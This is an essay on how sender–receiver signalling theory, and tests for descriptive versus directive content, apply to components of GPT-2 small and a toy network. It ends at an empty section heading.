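# Where to draw sender–receiver boundaries inside a neural network, and how content depends on the boundary

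## What would count as a sender, a signal and a receiver inside a neural network?

Philosophers, economists and biologists use sender–receiver models to explain how a physical state comes to carry meaning. One part of a system (the sender) produces the state, another part (the receiver) responds to it, and the meaning depends on how the two behaviors fit together. Philosophers have applied these models to speech, animal calls, hormones and nerve cells. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work internally, use similar terms when they say that components "write", "read" and "communicate". Anyone who takes those terms literally has to decide which part of the network is the sender and which is the receiver.

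GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, contains an example. A language model reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. At the position of "Potter", a component called L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) adds a vector that depends on the previous token, "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, later components called induction heads compare it with the vectors at earlier positions, find the match at "Potter", and raise the probability of "Potter" as the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out this mechanism in small models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every pair of components in GPT-2 small for how well the second could pick up what the first adds.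 For all five induction heads, L4H11 scored highest as the first component.

The same vector from L4H11 can seem to have descriptive or directive content, depending on what we count as its receiver. Descriptive content is about how things are and is true or false, while directive content is about what to do and is satisfied or unsatisfied. If the receiver is a single induction head, or strictly the part of it that does the matching, the vector works like a record that the token before this one was "Harry". If the receiver is everything from the induction heads to the model's output, the vector's effect is that "Potter" follows the next "Harry", which sounds more like an instruction to copy from here. One could object that steering a head's attention is already a kind of act, so even the single head gets an instruction. Any test for telling the two kinds of content apart needs a specified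 sender and receiver.

### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis built the original sender-receiver model in *Convention* (1969) to defend the idea of conventions of meaning against W. V. Quine. Planer and Godfrey-Smith retell his example in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere can organise the defence but sees only the church tower. They can coordinate by using one lantern for land and two for sea, or the reverse.

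Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, sets out the smallest version. There are two equally likely states, w₁ and w₂. The sender observes the state and sends one of two signals, m₁ or m₂, following a rule σ from states to signals. The receiver observes only the signal and performs one of two acts, a₁ or a₂, following a rule ρ from signals to acts. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act's number matches the state's, and 0 otherwise.

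Each side has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs earn 1 every time:

- σ sends m₁ in w₁ and m₂ in w₂, and ρ answers m₁ with a₁ and m₂ with a₂.
- σ sends m₂ in w₁ and m₁ in w₂, and ρ answers m₂ with a₁ and m₁ with a₂.

Two more pairs always earn 0, because both sides respond to their input but the two rules are mismatched. In the other twelve, at least one side ignores its input, and the average is ½. Lewis called the two perfect pairs signalling systems. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its rule alone. In a signalling system, any such change makes the result worse. The average falls to ½ if either side begins to ignore its input, and to 0 if either side swaps its responses. There are also equilibria in which both sides ignore their input, such as a sender that always sends m₁ with a receiver that always performs a₁. Changing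 one side's rule alone then leaves the average at ½.

The payoff depends on states and acts, not on signals. In one signalling system m₁ goes with w₁ and a₁, and in the other it goes with w₂ and a₂, so no physical description of m₁ could determine what it means. To know its meaning, one has to know the rule that produces it and the rule that responds to it, and therefore where the sender stops and the receiver begins. In Lewis's game the sender and receiver are two people, so this boundary is given from the start.

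### Selection in place of choice

Lewis's players are rational and hold beliefs about each other, which no layer of a network needs to do. Brian Skyrms removed this requirement in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) by showing that natural selection can produce the same matched rules in organisms with little or no psychology. The payoff then measures what a pair of rules brings about, such as offspring, so the players don't need preferences. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount, Skyrms later pointed out that the same result can come from any process that tends to keep successful dispositions and drop unsuccessful ones, including trial-and-error learning and imitation of successful individuals.

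Chen describes a learning version with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding a ball for each signal, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, holding a ball for each act. Each draws a ball from the relevant urn, sends the signal or performs the act it represents, and puts it back. If the act suits the state, both add another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn; otherwise nothing changes. At the start, the two options in each urn are equally likely. After one success, the sender will send the same signal in that state with probability ⅔, and the receiver will answer that signal with the same act with probability ⅔. With repetition, the pair can reach a signalling system. The contents of each side's urns come to depend on what the other side did, even though neither side's urns hold any information about the other's. Planer and Godfrey-Smith call this coadaptation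 and treat it as the core of communication.

Selection does not guarantee a signalling system. Skyrms reports in *Signals* that every equilibrium other than a signalling system is unstable under evolution when the states are equally likely, but the result depends on those equal odds. At odds of 90 to 10, a receiver that ignores all signals and always performs the act for the more common state already succeeds 90% of the time, so signalling can add much less. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, extended the model to games with several senders or receivers, which matters for networks.

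### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It keeps one vector for each token position, and in GPT-2 small that vector has 768 numbers. An embedding of the token and its position sets the starting value. Twelve layers then add to it in turn, each with twelve attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and a final step, the unembedding, converts the last vector into scores for the next token. Attention heads move information to a position from the positions before it. An MLP works on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream. What a given layer receives at position i is, in Wang's notation,

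x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ Δ_c(i)

where emb(t_i) and pos(i) are the embeddings of the token and of its position, and Δ_c(i) is whatever an earlier component c has added there.

The stream does no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) treats it as the only channel between components across layers and positions, so a signal from one layer to another must be a state of the stream. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it, so L4H11's vector is available to layer 11 as well as to layer 5.

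Information in the stream can be available to a component without affecting it, because each component reads the stream through fixed weight matrices that respond to some directions and ignore others. An attention head has three: one for queries (computed at the current position), one for keys (computed at each position and matched against the query) and one for values (what the head moves if there is a match). L4H11's vector enters the induction heads through their keys. Wang's score for a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R is C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where ‖·‖ measures the overall size of a matrix. It is 0 when the reader can pick up nothing that the writer adds, and it grows as their directions line up. Wang computes the score from weights alone, so a high score shows that a channel exists but not whether it carries anything on a given text.

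Training adjusts all these matrices together to lower a single number, the loss. For a language model the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It calculates these changes rather than drawing lots from urns, but it belongs to the same broad family of processes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a selection process and that the resulting weights encode the functions for which it selected the model. Training also makes components shape one another. L4H11 affects the loss only through what later components do with its output, so the adjustment to its weights depends on their weights, and the adjustment to theirs depends on what it writes. Wang's measurements are consistent with this. In a randomly initialised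 model the scores are at chance, but in two models from the open Pythia family, 61 to 84 per cent of the head-to-head scores for keys and queries were significantly above chance within the first thousand training steps. That is good evidence that writers and readers become matched during training, though the scores alone can't show whether both adjust or only one does.

All the components of a network share a single loss, so any division of the network yields two parts with perfectly common interests. Common interest therefore can't help us choose between divisions. This problem doesn't arise in Lewis's game, where the shared payoff links two parties who already exist.

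Two more terms come from interpretability. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations that responds to some property, for instance "the previous token was a name". A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, according to some researcher, carries out a particular task; L4H11 and the induction heads form one. Both terms are somewhat loose, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. They also note that one can describe a component's role by what activates it or by what its activation causes, and that it is better to do both. In Lewis's terms, the first description concerns the sender and the second concerns the receiver.

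### Cuts, narrow and wide

A cut is a choice of which components count as the sender, which state counts as the signal, and which components count as the receiver. A narrow sender or receiver is only the component next to the signal, while a wide sender is everything upstream of the signal and a wide receiver is everything downstream. For L4H11's vector, the narrow sender is L4H11, and the wide sender also includes the embeddings and every head and MLP in layers 0 to 3. The narrow receiver is one induction head, and the wide receiver is the MLP of layer 4, all of layers 5 to 11, and the unembedding.

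Many possible boundaries lie in between. The receiver could be all five induction heads, or a group of thirty that includes them, which Wang found by looking for clusters among the strongest scores. When Wang froze the outputs of the five at their average values, the model lost 60.8 per cent of its ability to copy repeated sequences. Freezing all thirty removed 94.7 per cent, while freezing random groups of the same size and spread over layers removed a median of 1.9 per cent. So the five heads that researchers identify by their behaviour are only part of the copying machinery. This is some reason to include more than those five in the receiver, but a limited one, because the experiment doesn't establish that all thirty heads respond to L4H11's vector.

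The three choices also constrain one another. If the signal is the whole stream vector at "Potter" just after the layer 4 heads, a sender as narrow as L4H11 no longer makes sense, because L4H11 is the source of only one of the 66 contributions that sum to that vector, leaving constant terms aside (sixty heads, four MLPs and two embeddings). The signal could also be smaller than a head's full output. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that language models represent features in small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read out.

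In some cases it is unclear whether there is a signal between two components at all. When one head feeds the values of another, Elhage and colleagues show that one can multiply the two heads' matrices together and treat the pair as a single "virtual attention head" with its own attention pattern and weights. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but the second has only one unit, so nothing passes from a sender to a receiver. L4H11 can't be treated this way because it feeds the induction heads' keys and so changes where they attend, which does not reduce to one combined movement of information.

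Philosophers have faced a version of this problem with brains. Planer and Godfrey-Smith accept that sender–receiver systems can exist inside an organism, but they warn that a receiver is "not just everything downstream of a putative representation", and a sender is not just everything upstream, since a chain of causes alone is not communication. The clearest cases involve two organisms with separate agendas and a passive sign between them that takes little effort to produce. Other cases are marginal to the extent that they lack a distinct sender and receiver. One of the roles can also be empty. In *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, Godfrey-Smith (2013) treats the genome as a memory that has no sender.

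Planer and Godfrey-Smith consider brains a doubtful case partly because the supposed channel is living tissue, which creates new patterns as well as passing old ones along. A transformer's residual stream is more like a channel, since it only adds and stores. But a transformer's components are less clearly distinct parties than a brain's, because one loss shapes them all and none has an agenda of its own. Planer and Godfrey-Smith also think that people see senders and receivers too readily, and then describe marginal cases in terms that hold only for clear ones. "Read" and "write" may be such terms. This warning applies most directly to the widest cuts, which include everything on either side of the signal. It doesn't support the narrowest cuts, though, since being next to a signal doesn't qualify a component as a receiver any more than being somewhere after it does.

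## What makes a signal a description or an instruction?

In Lewis's two-state game, a signal corresponds equally well to a state and to an act. Two lanterns in the church tower could mean that the British are coming by sea, or that Revere should organise the defence against an attack by sea, and both readings fit everything the sexton and Revere do. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, points out that signals in such games seem to be hybrids of assertion and directive. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, argued that this leaves their meaning unclear, and looked for a basic way to tell assertions from directives.

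Philosophers have proposed several tests. Some use only what the sender and receiver do, either how much each of them works out or how closely the signal correlates with states and with acts. Others use function, meaning the effects that explain why a signal and the response to it have persisted. Many of these philosophers call descriptive signals "indicative" and directive signals "imperative". Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, avoids these terms because grammar and content can differ. For example, "the door is open" is grammatically indicative, but people can use it to get someone to shut the door.

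### Which side has to deliberate

Lewis's test, as Huttegger sets it out, is based on discretion: a signal is descriptive if the receiver has to deliberate to reach the best outcome and the sender does not, and directive if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver must not. If their behaviour fits both definitions, the signal is neutral. The lantern signal is descriptive if the sexton reports what he sees and Revere works out what to do about it, and directive if the sexton works out the best defence and Revere carries it out.

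Huttegger suggests that the distinction between descriptions and instructions explains some animal calls better than sorting them by predator does. California ground squirrels seem to have separate alarm calls for aerial and ground predators. But they sometimes give the aerial call when a ground predator is already close, and the ground call when an aerial predator is still far away. The calls match urgency better than the kind of predator, so Huttegger reads the aerial call as an instruction to act at once and the ground call as a report. He treats the calls of vervet monkeys similarly. After a leopard call the monkeys usually run straight up a tree, while after a snake call they stand up, look around and then have to decide what to do.

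To make the distinction part of the game itself, Huttegger lets each player choose whether to deliberate (d) or not (n). There are still two states, two signals and two acts. With the state first, then the sender's choice, the act and the receiver's choice, the payoffs are

U(w₁, d, a₁, n) = U(w₂, n, a₂, d) = 1

and 0 for every other combination. Chen gives an example. In w₁ a predator is attacking from the air, and a receiver that stops to think will get caught, so the sender has to do the thinking. In w₂ a predator is nearby but poses no immediate threat, and the receiver has time to pick a sturdy tree.

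Each player has four options in each of two situations, and so has sixteen strategies. Of the 256 possible pairs of strategies, only two earn 1 every time. In one of them, the sender deliberates and sends m₁ in w₁, and sends m₂ without deliberating in w₂. The receiver answers m₁ with a₁ without deliberating, and deliberates before answering m₂ with a₂. By Lewis's criteria, m₁ is directive and m₂ is descriptive. The other pair is the same with the signals swapped.

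Kevin Zollman objected that both signals in this game still carry complete information about the state and the act, whereas we would expect a description to carry information mainly about the state and an instruction mainly about the act. Franke objected that linguists don't identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated. Chen replies that Huttegger was also modelling animal signals, for which evidence about grammar isn't available.

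A bigger difficulty for neural networks is that Huttegger counts as deliberation any mechanism that processes inputs and eventually produces an output. Every attention head and MLP in a transformer does that, with the same kind of calculation on every input, so by this definition every component always deliberates. Shea finds a similar problem in simple brain systems, where there is processing on both sides of a signal but no clear line between automatic and non-automatic processing. Part of Lewis's idea still applies, though. Huttegger observes that a receiver has to combine a description with other information to choose an efficient act. Researchers can test whether a network component does this by varying its other inputs and seeing whether its response to the signal changes.

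### Information about states and about acts

Zollman's own test, from *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011), uses information instead of deliberation. As Chen states it, a signal is descriptive if and only if it carries perfect information about the state but not about the act, and directive if and only if it carries perfect information about the act but not about the state. A signal carries perfect information about the state when one state has probability 1 given the signal, and likewise for acts.

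In Lewis's signalling systems, P(w₁ | m₁) and P(a₁ | m₁) are both 1, so their signals get neither label. Zollman therefore added a second receiver. In w₁, receiver 1 should perform a₁ and receiver 2 should perform a₂, and in w₂ they should do the reverse. (Chen's formula rewards the same pair of acts in both states, but this must be a misprint, since the equilibria he then describes would earn nothing in w₂.) The sender may send each receiver a different signal. Everyone succeeds every time in two kinds of equilibrium, which Zollman calls a-equilibria (for assertive) and d-equilibria (for directive).

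| | Signals to receivers 1 and 2 in w₁ | Signals to receivers 1 and 2 in w₂ | Rule of receiver 1 | Rule of receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-equilibrium | m₁, m₁ | m₂, m₂ | m₁ → a₁, m₂ → a₂ | m₁ → a₂, m₂ → a₁ |
| d-equilibrium | m₁, m₂ | m₂, m₁ | m₁ → a₁, m₂ → a₂ | m₁ → a₁, m₂ → a₂ |

In the a-equilibrium, m₁ is a description. It occurs only in w₁, so P(w₁ | m₁) = 1, but one receiver responds with a₁ and the other with a₂, so P(a₁ | m₁) = ½ averaged over the two receivers. In the d-equilibrium, m₁ is an instruction. Every receiver of m₁ performs a₁, so P(a₁ | m₁) = 1, but the sender uses m₁ in both states, each time for a different receiver, so P(w₁ | m₁) = ½ if the states are equally likely.

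The receivers perform the same acts in the same states in both equilibria, so someone who saw only the states and acts could not tell whether the signals were descriptions or instructions. The equilibria differ only in their code, and we can see the difference only by considering both receivers. For receiver 1 alone, m₁ goes with w₁ and a₁ in either equilibrium.

This is probably the easiest test to apply to a network, because it needs only frequencies. But few signals in a trained network carry perfect information about anything, so in practice one would have to compare amounts. Shea presents Zollman's idea as such a comparison, in which descriptions carry more information about states and instructions carry more about acts. The result then depends on how finely we divide states and acts. Suppose there are four equally likely states, two for each of two acts, and a signal that identifies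 the state exactly. The signal carries two bits about the state and one bit about the act, so it looks more descriptive. If we treat the two states that call for the same act as one state, the signal carries one bit about the state and one about the act, so it no longer looks more descriptive.

### A marker inside the signal

Chen points out that natural languages often mark the difference between descriptions and instructions, a feature missing from both Huttegger's game and Zollman's. "The door is closed" and "Close the door" concern the same state of affairs, and the wording shows which is which. The signals in these games have no parts, so no part can serve as a marker. In Zollman's game, descriptions and instructions also never occur in the same equilibrium.

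In Chen's game a state has three components, x, y and z, each of which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sender observes x and y, and the receiver observes z. A signal has two parts, n and m, each with two possible values. The best act depends on the state as follows:

- If x = 1, the receiver should perform a₁ when y = 1 and a₂ when y = 2. The value of z makes no difference.
- If x = 2, the receiver should perform a₁ when y and z are equal and a₂ when they differ.

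Suppose n comes to track x and m comes to track y. When the receiver gets n₁ with m₁, it can perform a₁ straight away, but when it gets n₂ with m₁, it can infer that y = 1 and still has to consult z. Chen therefore reads n₁ as an imperative marker and n₂ as an indicative marker, while m₁ concerns the same state of affairs in both signals. On this approach, a signal is directive if one of its parts, combined with the others, makes the signal sufficient by itself to determine the act.

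There are 24 ways to match the four combinations of x and y with the four signals. In eight of them, each part of the signal tracks one component of the state, and in the other sixteen at least one part tracks no single component. Chen simulated players that learned by reinforcement, as in the urn model. When the players reached one of these 24 arrangements, it was one of the eight about a third of the time, as expected if all 24 were equally likely. So learning can produce a marker, but the simulations don't show that it favours markers.

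One could object that n only reports x, which would make every signal in the game a description. Chen accepts this reading as legitimate and claims only that his own is also plausible. The objection seems strong to me as a point about meaning, but the game still shows that whether a signal determines the receiver's act depends on what else the receiver can observe. In a transformer, the equivalent of Chen's marker would be a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a later component uses its other inputs.

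### What the signal is for

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) introduces signals that describe and direct at once, using the example of a hen that finds food and calls her chicks, who come and eat. Millikan's account rests on proper function, which is roughly whatever a type of thing has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. A representation is directive when it has the proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about its satisfaction condition. It is descriptive when its users can perform their own functions in the designed way only if some condition holds, and that condition is its truth condition.

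The hen's call meets both definitions. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. That response feeds them only if there is food, so the call also describes food as being there. Millikan stresses that such a signal is simpler than a description joined to an instruction. To use a pure description, an animal must combine it with a representation of a goal, and to use a pure instruction, it must combine it with a representation of facts. Both require some capacity for practical inference. The chicks don't need that capacity, because the call connects directly with action. If the call instead produced a belief about food that the chick then combined with a desire to eat, Millikan would not class it as a pushmi-pullyu representation.

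To apply this test, we need to know what the receiver normally does with the signal, what has to be true for that response to succeed, and which of that response's effects explain why the signal exists. If training is a form of selection, a network's training history can supply the third. The signal's current correlations can't, because a signal may fail most of the time and still have its function.

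Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the account covers far too much. His target is Millikan's style of theory, which defines representations by the functions of their senders and receivers. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Necessarily, a state R is a representation if and only if it stands between a sender and a receiver with suitable functions. The sender's function is to help the receiver by producing R when some state of affairs S obtains, and the receiver's function is to produce some effect E.
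2. The simplest explanation of how the receiver has performed its function mentions S. On this theory, that is enough for R to describe S.
3. R is supposed to make the receiver produce E. On the pushmi-pullyu account, that is enough for R to direct the receiver to produce E.
4. So, necessarily, every representation both describes and directs.

If Artiga is right, the account can't explain how purely descriptive or purely directive representations arise, although explaining this was one of its main attractions. Every signal in a trained network would also count as both a description and an instruction, so moving the sender–receiver boundary could change only what the signal describes and what it directs the receiver to do.

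Defenders could reply that a signal has directive content only when it is supposed to produce some particular effect. Artiga answers with an imaginary case in which a beaver splashes the water with its tail, and some beavers hide, others run, others guard the burrow and others stop to think. The splash still describes a predator, because all these responses were useful only when there was one. But to conclude this, we had to pick out a definite set of responses, and the splash is supposed to produce some member of that set. So it still has directive content, even if very broad.

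Shea replies that "hide or run or guard the burrow or think" is a poor candidate for content, because such a loose disjunction rarely helps to explain how a system succeeds. This seems right, but it leaves open how varied the responses have to be before a signal stops being an instruction. Different responses can also achieve the same thing. If every response protects the beavers from the predator, the splash might be an instruction to stay safe, with no particular movement specified.

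*Directive Content* (Butlin, 2021) gives an even harder case. An internal state that makes an animal more likely to turn left could be an instruction to turn left, or a description of turning left as having a certain value. Butlin contrasts a Liberal View of directive content, which he thinks people might take as the default, with a Strict View that he considers a serious alternative. Finding that the receiver compares several such states and acts on the strongest would not settle the question, because the states could be estimates of value or, as Shea allows, competing instructions of different strengths. Knowing how learning corrects the state may help. If learning adjusts it to match the reward that followed, that favours the descriptive reading, though the state could still be an instruction as well.

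### Shea's test without a sender or receiver

Shea keeps the idea of function but gives up the requirement that a representation have a producer and a consumer. He starts from a whole system S and its task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or the system's own persistence has stabilised. A component R can have content when its correlation with some condition C helps to explain directly how S achieves those outcomes. His two definitions then come to this:

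- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of that explanation.
- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when R occurs is part of that explanation, and the explanation does not go through R's producing C.

Shea also states the distinction informally. There would be no point in producing a signal R as an instruction if condition C already held, whereas the point of a description is that C holds, or is likely to by the time the system acts.

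The last clause of the second definition stops every instruction from also counting as a description of its own success, but it still allows a signal to be both. When the brain issues a motor command to raise the right arm, other motor systems use the same command to tense muscles in the legs and pelvis before any feedback arrives. The command instructs the arm to rise and also describes it as about to be up, because the balancing movements would be useless or harmful if it weren't, and would work just as well if the command had merely detected the coming movement. A test based on correlations alone would miss the description, since the command correlates mainly with an output. Shea therefore expects descriptions and instructions to differ often in whether they correlate more tightly with inputs or outputs, but doesn't define them by that difference.

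Shea also discusses a system closer to a neural network, in the prefrontal cortex, which Mante and colleagues described in 2013. The task is to choose left or right according to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on context. One internal state varies with both colour and motion, and another varies with context. The system combines them into a third state that drives the choice. Shea counts the first two as descriptive and the third as directive. The third also correlates with a mixed fact about the input, such as "mostly red or mostly moving left", but this correlation doesn't help explain how the system performs the task, because other components track colour, motion and context more closely.

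So this test needs a boundary around the whole system, an account of what the system is for, and a list of its other working parts, but it doesn't need a sender or a receiver. Choosing a different system or different parts could change which correlations are explanatory.

### From an instruction to a goal

When a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. It seems excessive to say that the neuron represents contraction as a goal, though many people would call the firing an instruction to contract. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such a state a trigger, meaning that it reliably causes a specific behaviour and that an ordinary causal explanation covers everything it does. The heart is another example, since its contractions distribute oxygen around the body and describing them as a command to do so adds nothing.

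For Ward, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome in a way that is "decouplable" from any particular behaviour. Her main example is a state in a primate's premotor cortex that causes grasping. The animal may use different fingers or move its arm along a different path, depending on the object and where its hand starts. Because the outcome stays the same while the movements vary, saying that the state represents the outcome helps to explain the animal's success.

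The state's contribution has to be specific, meaning roughly that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. This excludes brain states that maintain balance, which contribute to throwing a ball but also to almost everything else. The condition is also counterfactual, so a state that has always produced grasping by the same movement still qualifies if it would have produced a different movement if an obstacle had blocked the way.

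This appears to contradict Lewis, Huttegger and Zollman, for whom a tighter link between signal and act makes a signal more directive. Ward replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind of content it has. She adds that the two views are compatible if the tight link is with an outcome and the loose link is with the behaviours that achieve it. By Zollman's measure, the premotor state carries little information about the act if we list acts as exact movements, but it may carry nearly perfect information if we list them as outcomes.

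Ward's condition is demanding, and she accepts that many states neuroscientists call representations would lose their content under it. Shea objects to Carolyn Price's similar requirement because motor commands could lose their content, even though they are important in explaining behaviour. The disagreement is partly about when to use the word "directive". One can accept Shea's view that a command for a single movement has directive content, and use Ward's condition to decide when there is also goal content. A system can have a goal in this sense without noticing when it has succeeded. Some philosophers do require this noticing for directive content, but Shea argues that checking for success is a further level of sophistication.

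The weak point of Ward's condition is how to count behaviours. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, so one could say it has many ways of causing a contraction. Similarly, a heart beating at 80 beats a minute could count as behaving differently from one beating at 90. Ward suggests that the purpose of an explanation might determine which differences count, though whether a state is a representation would then depend on that purpose. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the representation treats them differently. This would again require identifying a receiver, and Ward warns that it could be circular.

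Several induction heads can use L4H11's vector to raise the probability of "Potter". These heads work in parallel, much like the motoneuron's many junctions, and having several routes to one outcome doesn't establish that the vector has goal content. To support that claim, researchers would need to show that the vector leads to different behaviour when circumstances change and that the same outcome still follows.

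The tests therefore require different information about a network, and only some of it comes from the sender and receiver themselves:

| Test | Descriptive if | Directive if | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The receiver has to deliberate and the sender does not | The sender has to deliberate and the receiver must not | How each side gets from its input to its output, and what discretion it has |
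| Huttegger | As for Lewis, with deliberation as a move in the game | As for Lewis, with deliberation as a move in the game | Which side deliberates in each state, and how this affects the payoff |
| Zollman | The signal carries perfect information about the state but not the act | The signal carries perfect information about the act but not the state | How often each signal occurs in each state, how often each act follows it, and which receivers count |
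| Chen | The marked signal leaves the act open until the receiver consults something else | The marked signal settles the act by itself | The parts of the signal, and what else the receiver can observe |
| Millikan | The receiver's response works as designed only if the condition holds | The signal's function is to guide the receiver to bring the condition about | The receiver's normal response, what its success depends on, and the history of selection or training |
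| Shea | The condition's obtaining explains success, but not because the signal produces it | The signal's producing the condition explains success | The limits of the whole system, its task functions and its other working parts |
| Ward (for goal content) | Not applicable | The state contributes specifically to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours | The outcome, the behaviours available in other circumstances, and a rule for counting behaviours as different |

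## Can the same signal change from description to instruction when only the boundary moves?

Content depends on the boundary in an interesting way only if the same signal, on the same occasions, is classified differently because we have redrawn the sender or the receiver. Comparing L4H11's vector with the whole residual stream at "Potter" doesn't test this. They are different physical states with different causes and effects, so one could be a description and the other an instruction simply because they are different signals.

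Redrawing the boundaries doesn't change the network's weights, activations or output. But in Lewis's model, the state is whatever the sender observes, and the act is whatever the receiver does. A larger sender responds to something further back, and a larger receiver does something further on, so we compare the same signal with a different state or act. Zollman's test makes this effect easy to calculate.

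### One receiver or two

In Zollman's a-equilibrium both receivers get the same message, and in his d-equilibrium they get different ones. If we count only receiver 1, the two equilibria look alike, because P(w₁ | m₁) = P(a₁ | m₁) = 1 in both. If we count only receiver 2, the pairings differ. In the a-equilibrium m₁ reaches receiver 2 only in w₁ and leads to a₂, while in the d-equilibrium it reaches receiver 2 only in w₂ and leads to a₁. With either receiver alone, the message carries perfect information about both the state and the act, as in Lewis's game, so it is not labelled a description or an instruction in either equilibrium, and that contrast between them is lost.

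The contrast also disappears if we treat the two receivers as parts of one larger receiver whose act is the pair of their acts. Both m₁ in the a-equilibrium and the message pair (m₁, m₂) in the d-equilibrium then occur only in w₁ and always produce the pair of acts (a₁, a₂). So Zollman's labels apply only if we keep the two receivers separate and average their responses.

The signal stays the same in the a-equilibrium, where one message goes to both receivers and we change only whose response counts. In the d-equilibrium, m₁ goes to receiver 1 in one state and to receiver 2 in the other. Leaving out receiver 2 therefore leaves out half the occasions on which m₁ occurs, which comes close to choosing a different signal. So only the a-equilibrium is a clean case of a label changing with the boundary. Its message is descriptive for the two receivers on average and unlabelled for either alone.

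The a-equilibrium is also more like a transformer. L4H11 writes one vector at "Potter", and all five induction heads can read it. We could average their responses to find what a typical head does with the vector, or join them to find what the heads do together. Since the heads all feed one output, joining seems at least as natural as averaging. Averaging makes more sense in some of the games behind *ELCC* (2024), a collection of languages that artificial agents developed by signalling to one another. In one of these games, each round pairs a random sender with a random receiver from a population, so only one receiver responds at a time and there is no joint response to consider.

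### Four boundaries around one signal

A small network, made up for illustration, lets us move the sender and the receiver separately. Its task is to light a lamp when two sensors disagree. The sensors give readings w and d. A third input, c, indicates the wiring of the lamp's switch: if c = 0 the lamp is on when the switch is up, and if c = 1 it is on when the switch is down. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. XOR is the operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Four components work in sequence:

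- The comparer computes u = w XOR d.
- The transmitter copies u, and its output is the signal m.
- The relay copies m, and its output is r.
- The controller computes a = r XOR c. The switch goes up if a = 1 and down if a = 0.

The signal is always m. The narrow sender is the transmitter, which receives only u, and the wide sender also includes the comparer, which receives w and d. The narrow receiver is the relay, and the wide receiver also includes the controller.

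Suppose m = 1. Then u is certainly 1, but the readings (w, d) could be (0, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability ½. The relay's output is certainly 1, but the switch goes up if c = 0 and down if c = 1, again each with probability ½. The calculation for m = 0 is the same with the values changed. Zollman's test then gives these results:

| Sender | Receiver | Probability of the actual state, given m | Probability of the actual act, given m | Result |
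|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 1 | 1 | No label (perfect information about both) |
| Narrow | Wide | 1 | ½ | Descriptive |
| Wide | Narrow | ½ | 1 | Directive |
| Wide | Wide | ½ | ½ | No label (perfect information about neither) |

By Zollman's test, the same state of the same network is a description under one boundary and an instruction under another.

The boundary has its effect through the lists of states and acts. It limits what can go on them, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide the states and acts. The transmitter alone doesn't observe the readings w and d, and the switch position is not one of the acts of the relay alone. The wide sender loses perfect information only because we listed the four pairs of readings separately. If we list just two states, "the sensors agree" and "the sensors disagree", m identifies the state again, and widening the sender makes no difference.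 Something similar is possible on the other side if we list acts by whether they light the lamp, which depends on the switch and the wiring together.

Lewis's test gives similar results if we take "discretion" loosely to mean combining several inputs. Lewis calls a signal neutral "if neither or both are discretionary" (quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, 2020). The transmitter and the relay only copy, while the comparer and the controller each combine two inputs. So m is neutral when both sides are narrow or both are wide, descriptive when only the receiver is wide, and directive when only the sender is wide.

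Moving the boundary can also change a message between people from description to instruction. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* mentions doctors, who usually tell patients what to do rather than what is wrong with them. If a receptionist phones a patient with the doctor's instructions, the receptionist has no discretion over the message, but the practice as a whole does. Most people would still call the message an instruction, which suggests they count the doctor as part of the sender.

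Ward's condition for goal content gives the opposite result. When c varies, m = 1 sometimes sends the switch up and sometimes down, but the lamp comes on every time because a XOR c = m. Changing m also changes whether the lamp is lit, so m makes a specific contribution to that outcome through two different behaviours. m can therefore have the goal content "light the lamp" with the wide receiver, whichever sender we choose. With the narrow receiver, m is only a trigger, because the relay has only one way of responding to it. Under the narrow sender and wide receiver, the variation in the switch makes m purely descriptive on Zollman's account but gives it goal content on Ward's.

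The conflict depends on what we count as the act. Ward notes that a behaviour in one context can be an outcome in another. If we move the receiver's boundary outwards again, to include the switch and the lamp, the act becomes "the lamp is on" and m carries perfect information about it. Under Zollman's test, m then has no label with the narrow sender and is directive with the wide one.

### Comparing amounts of information

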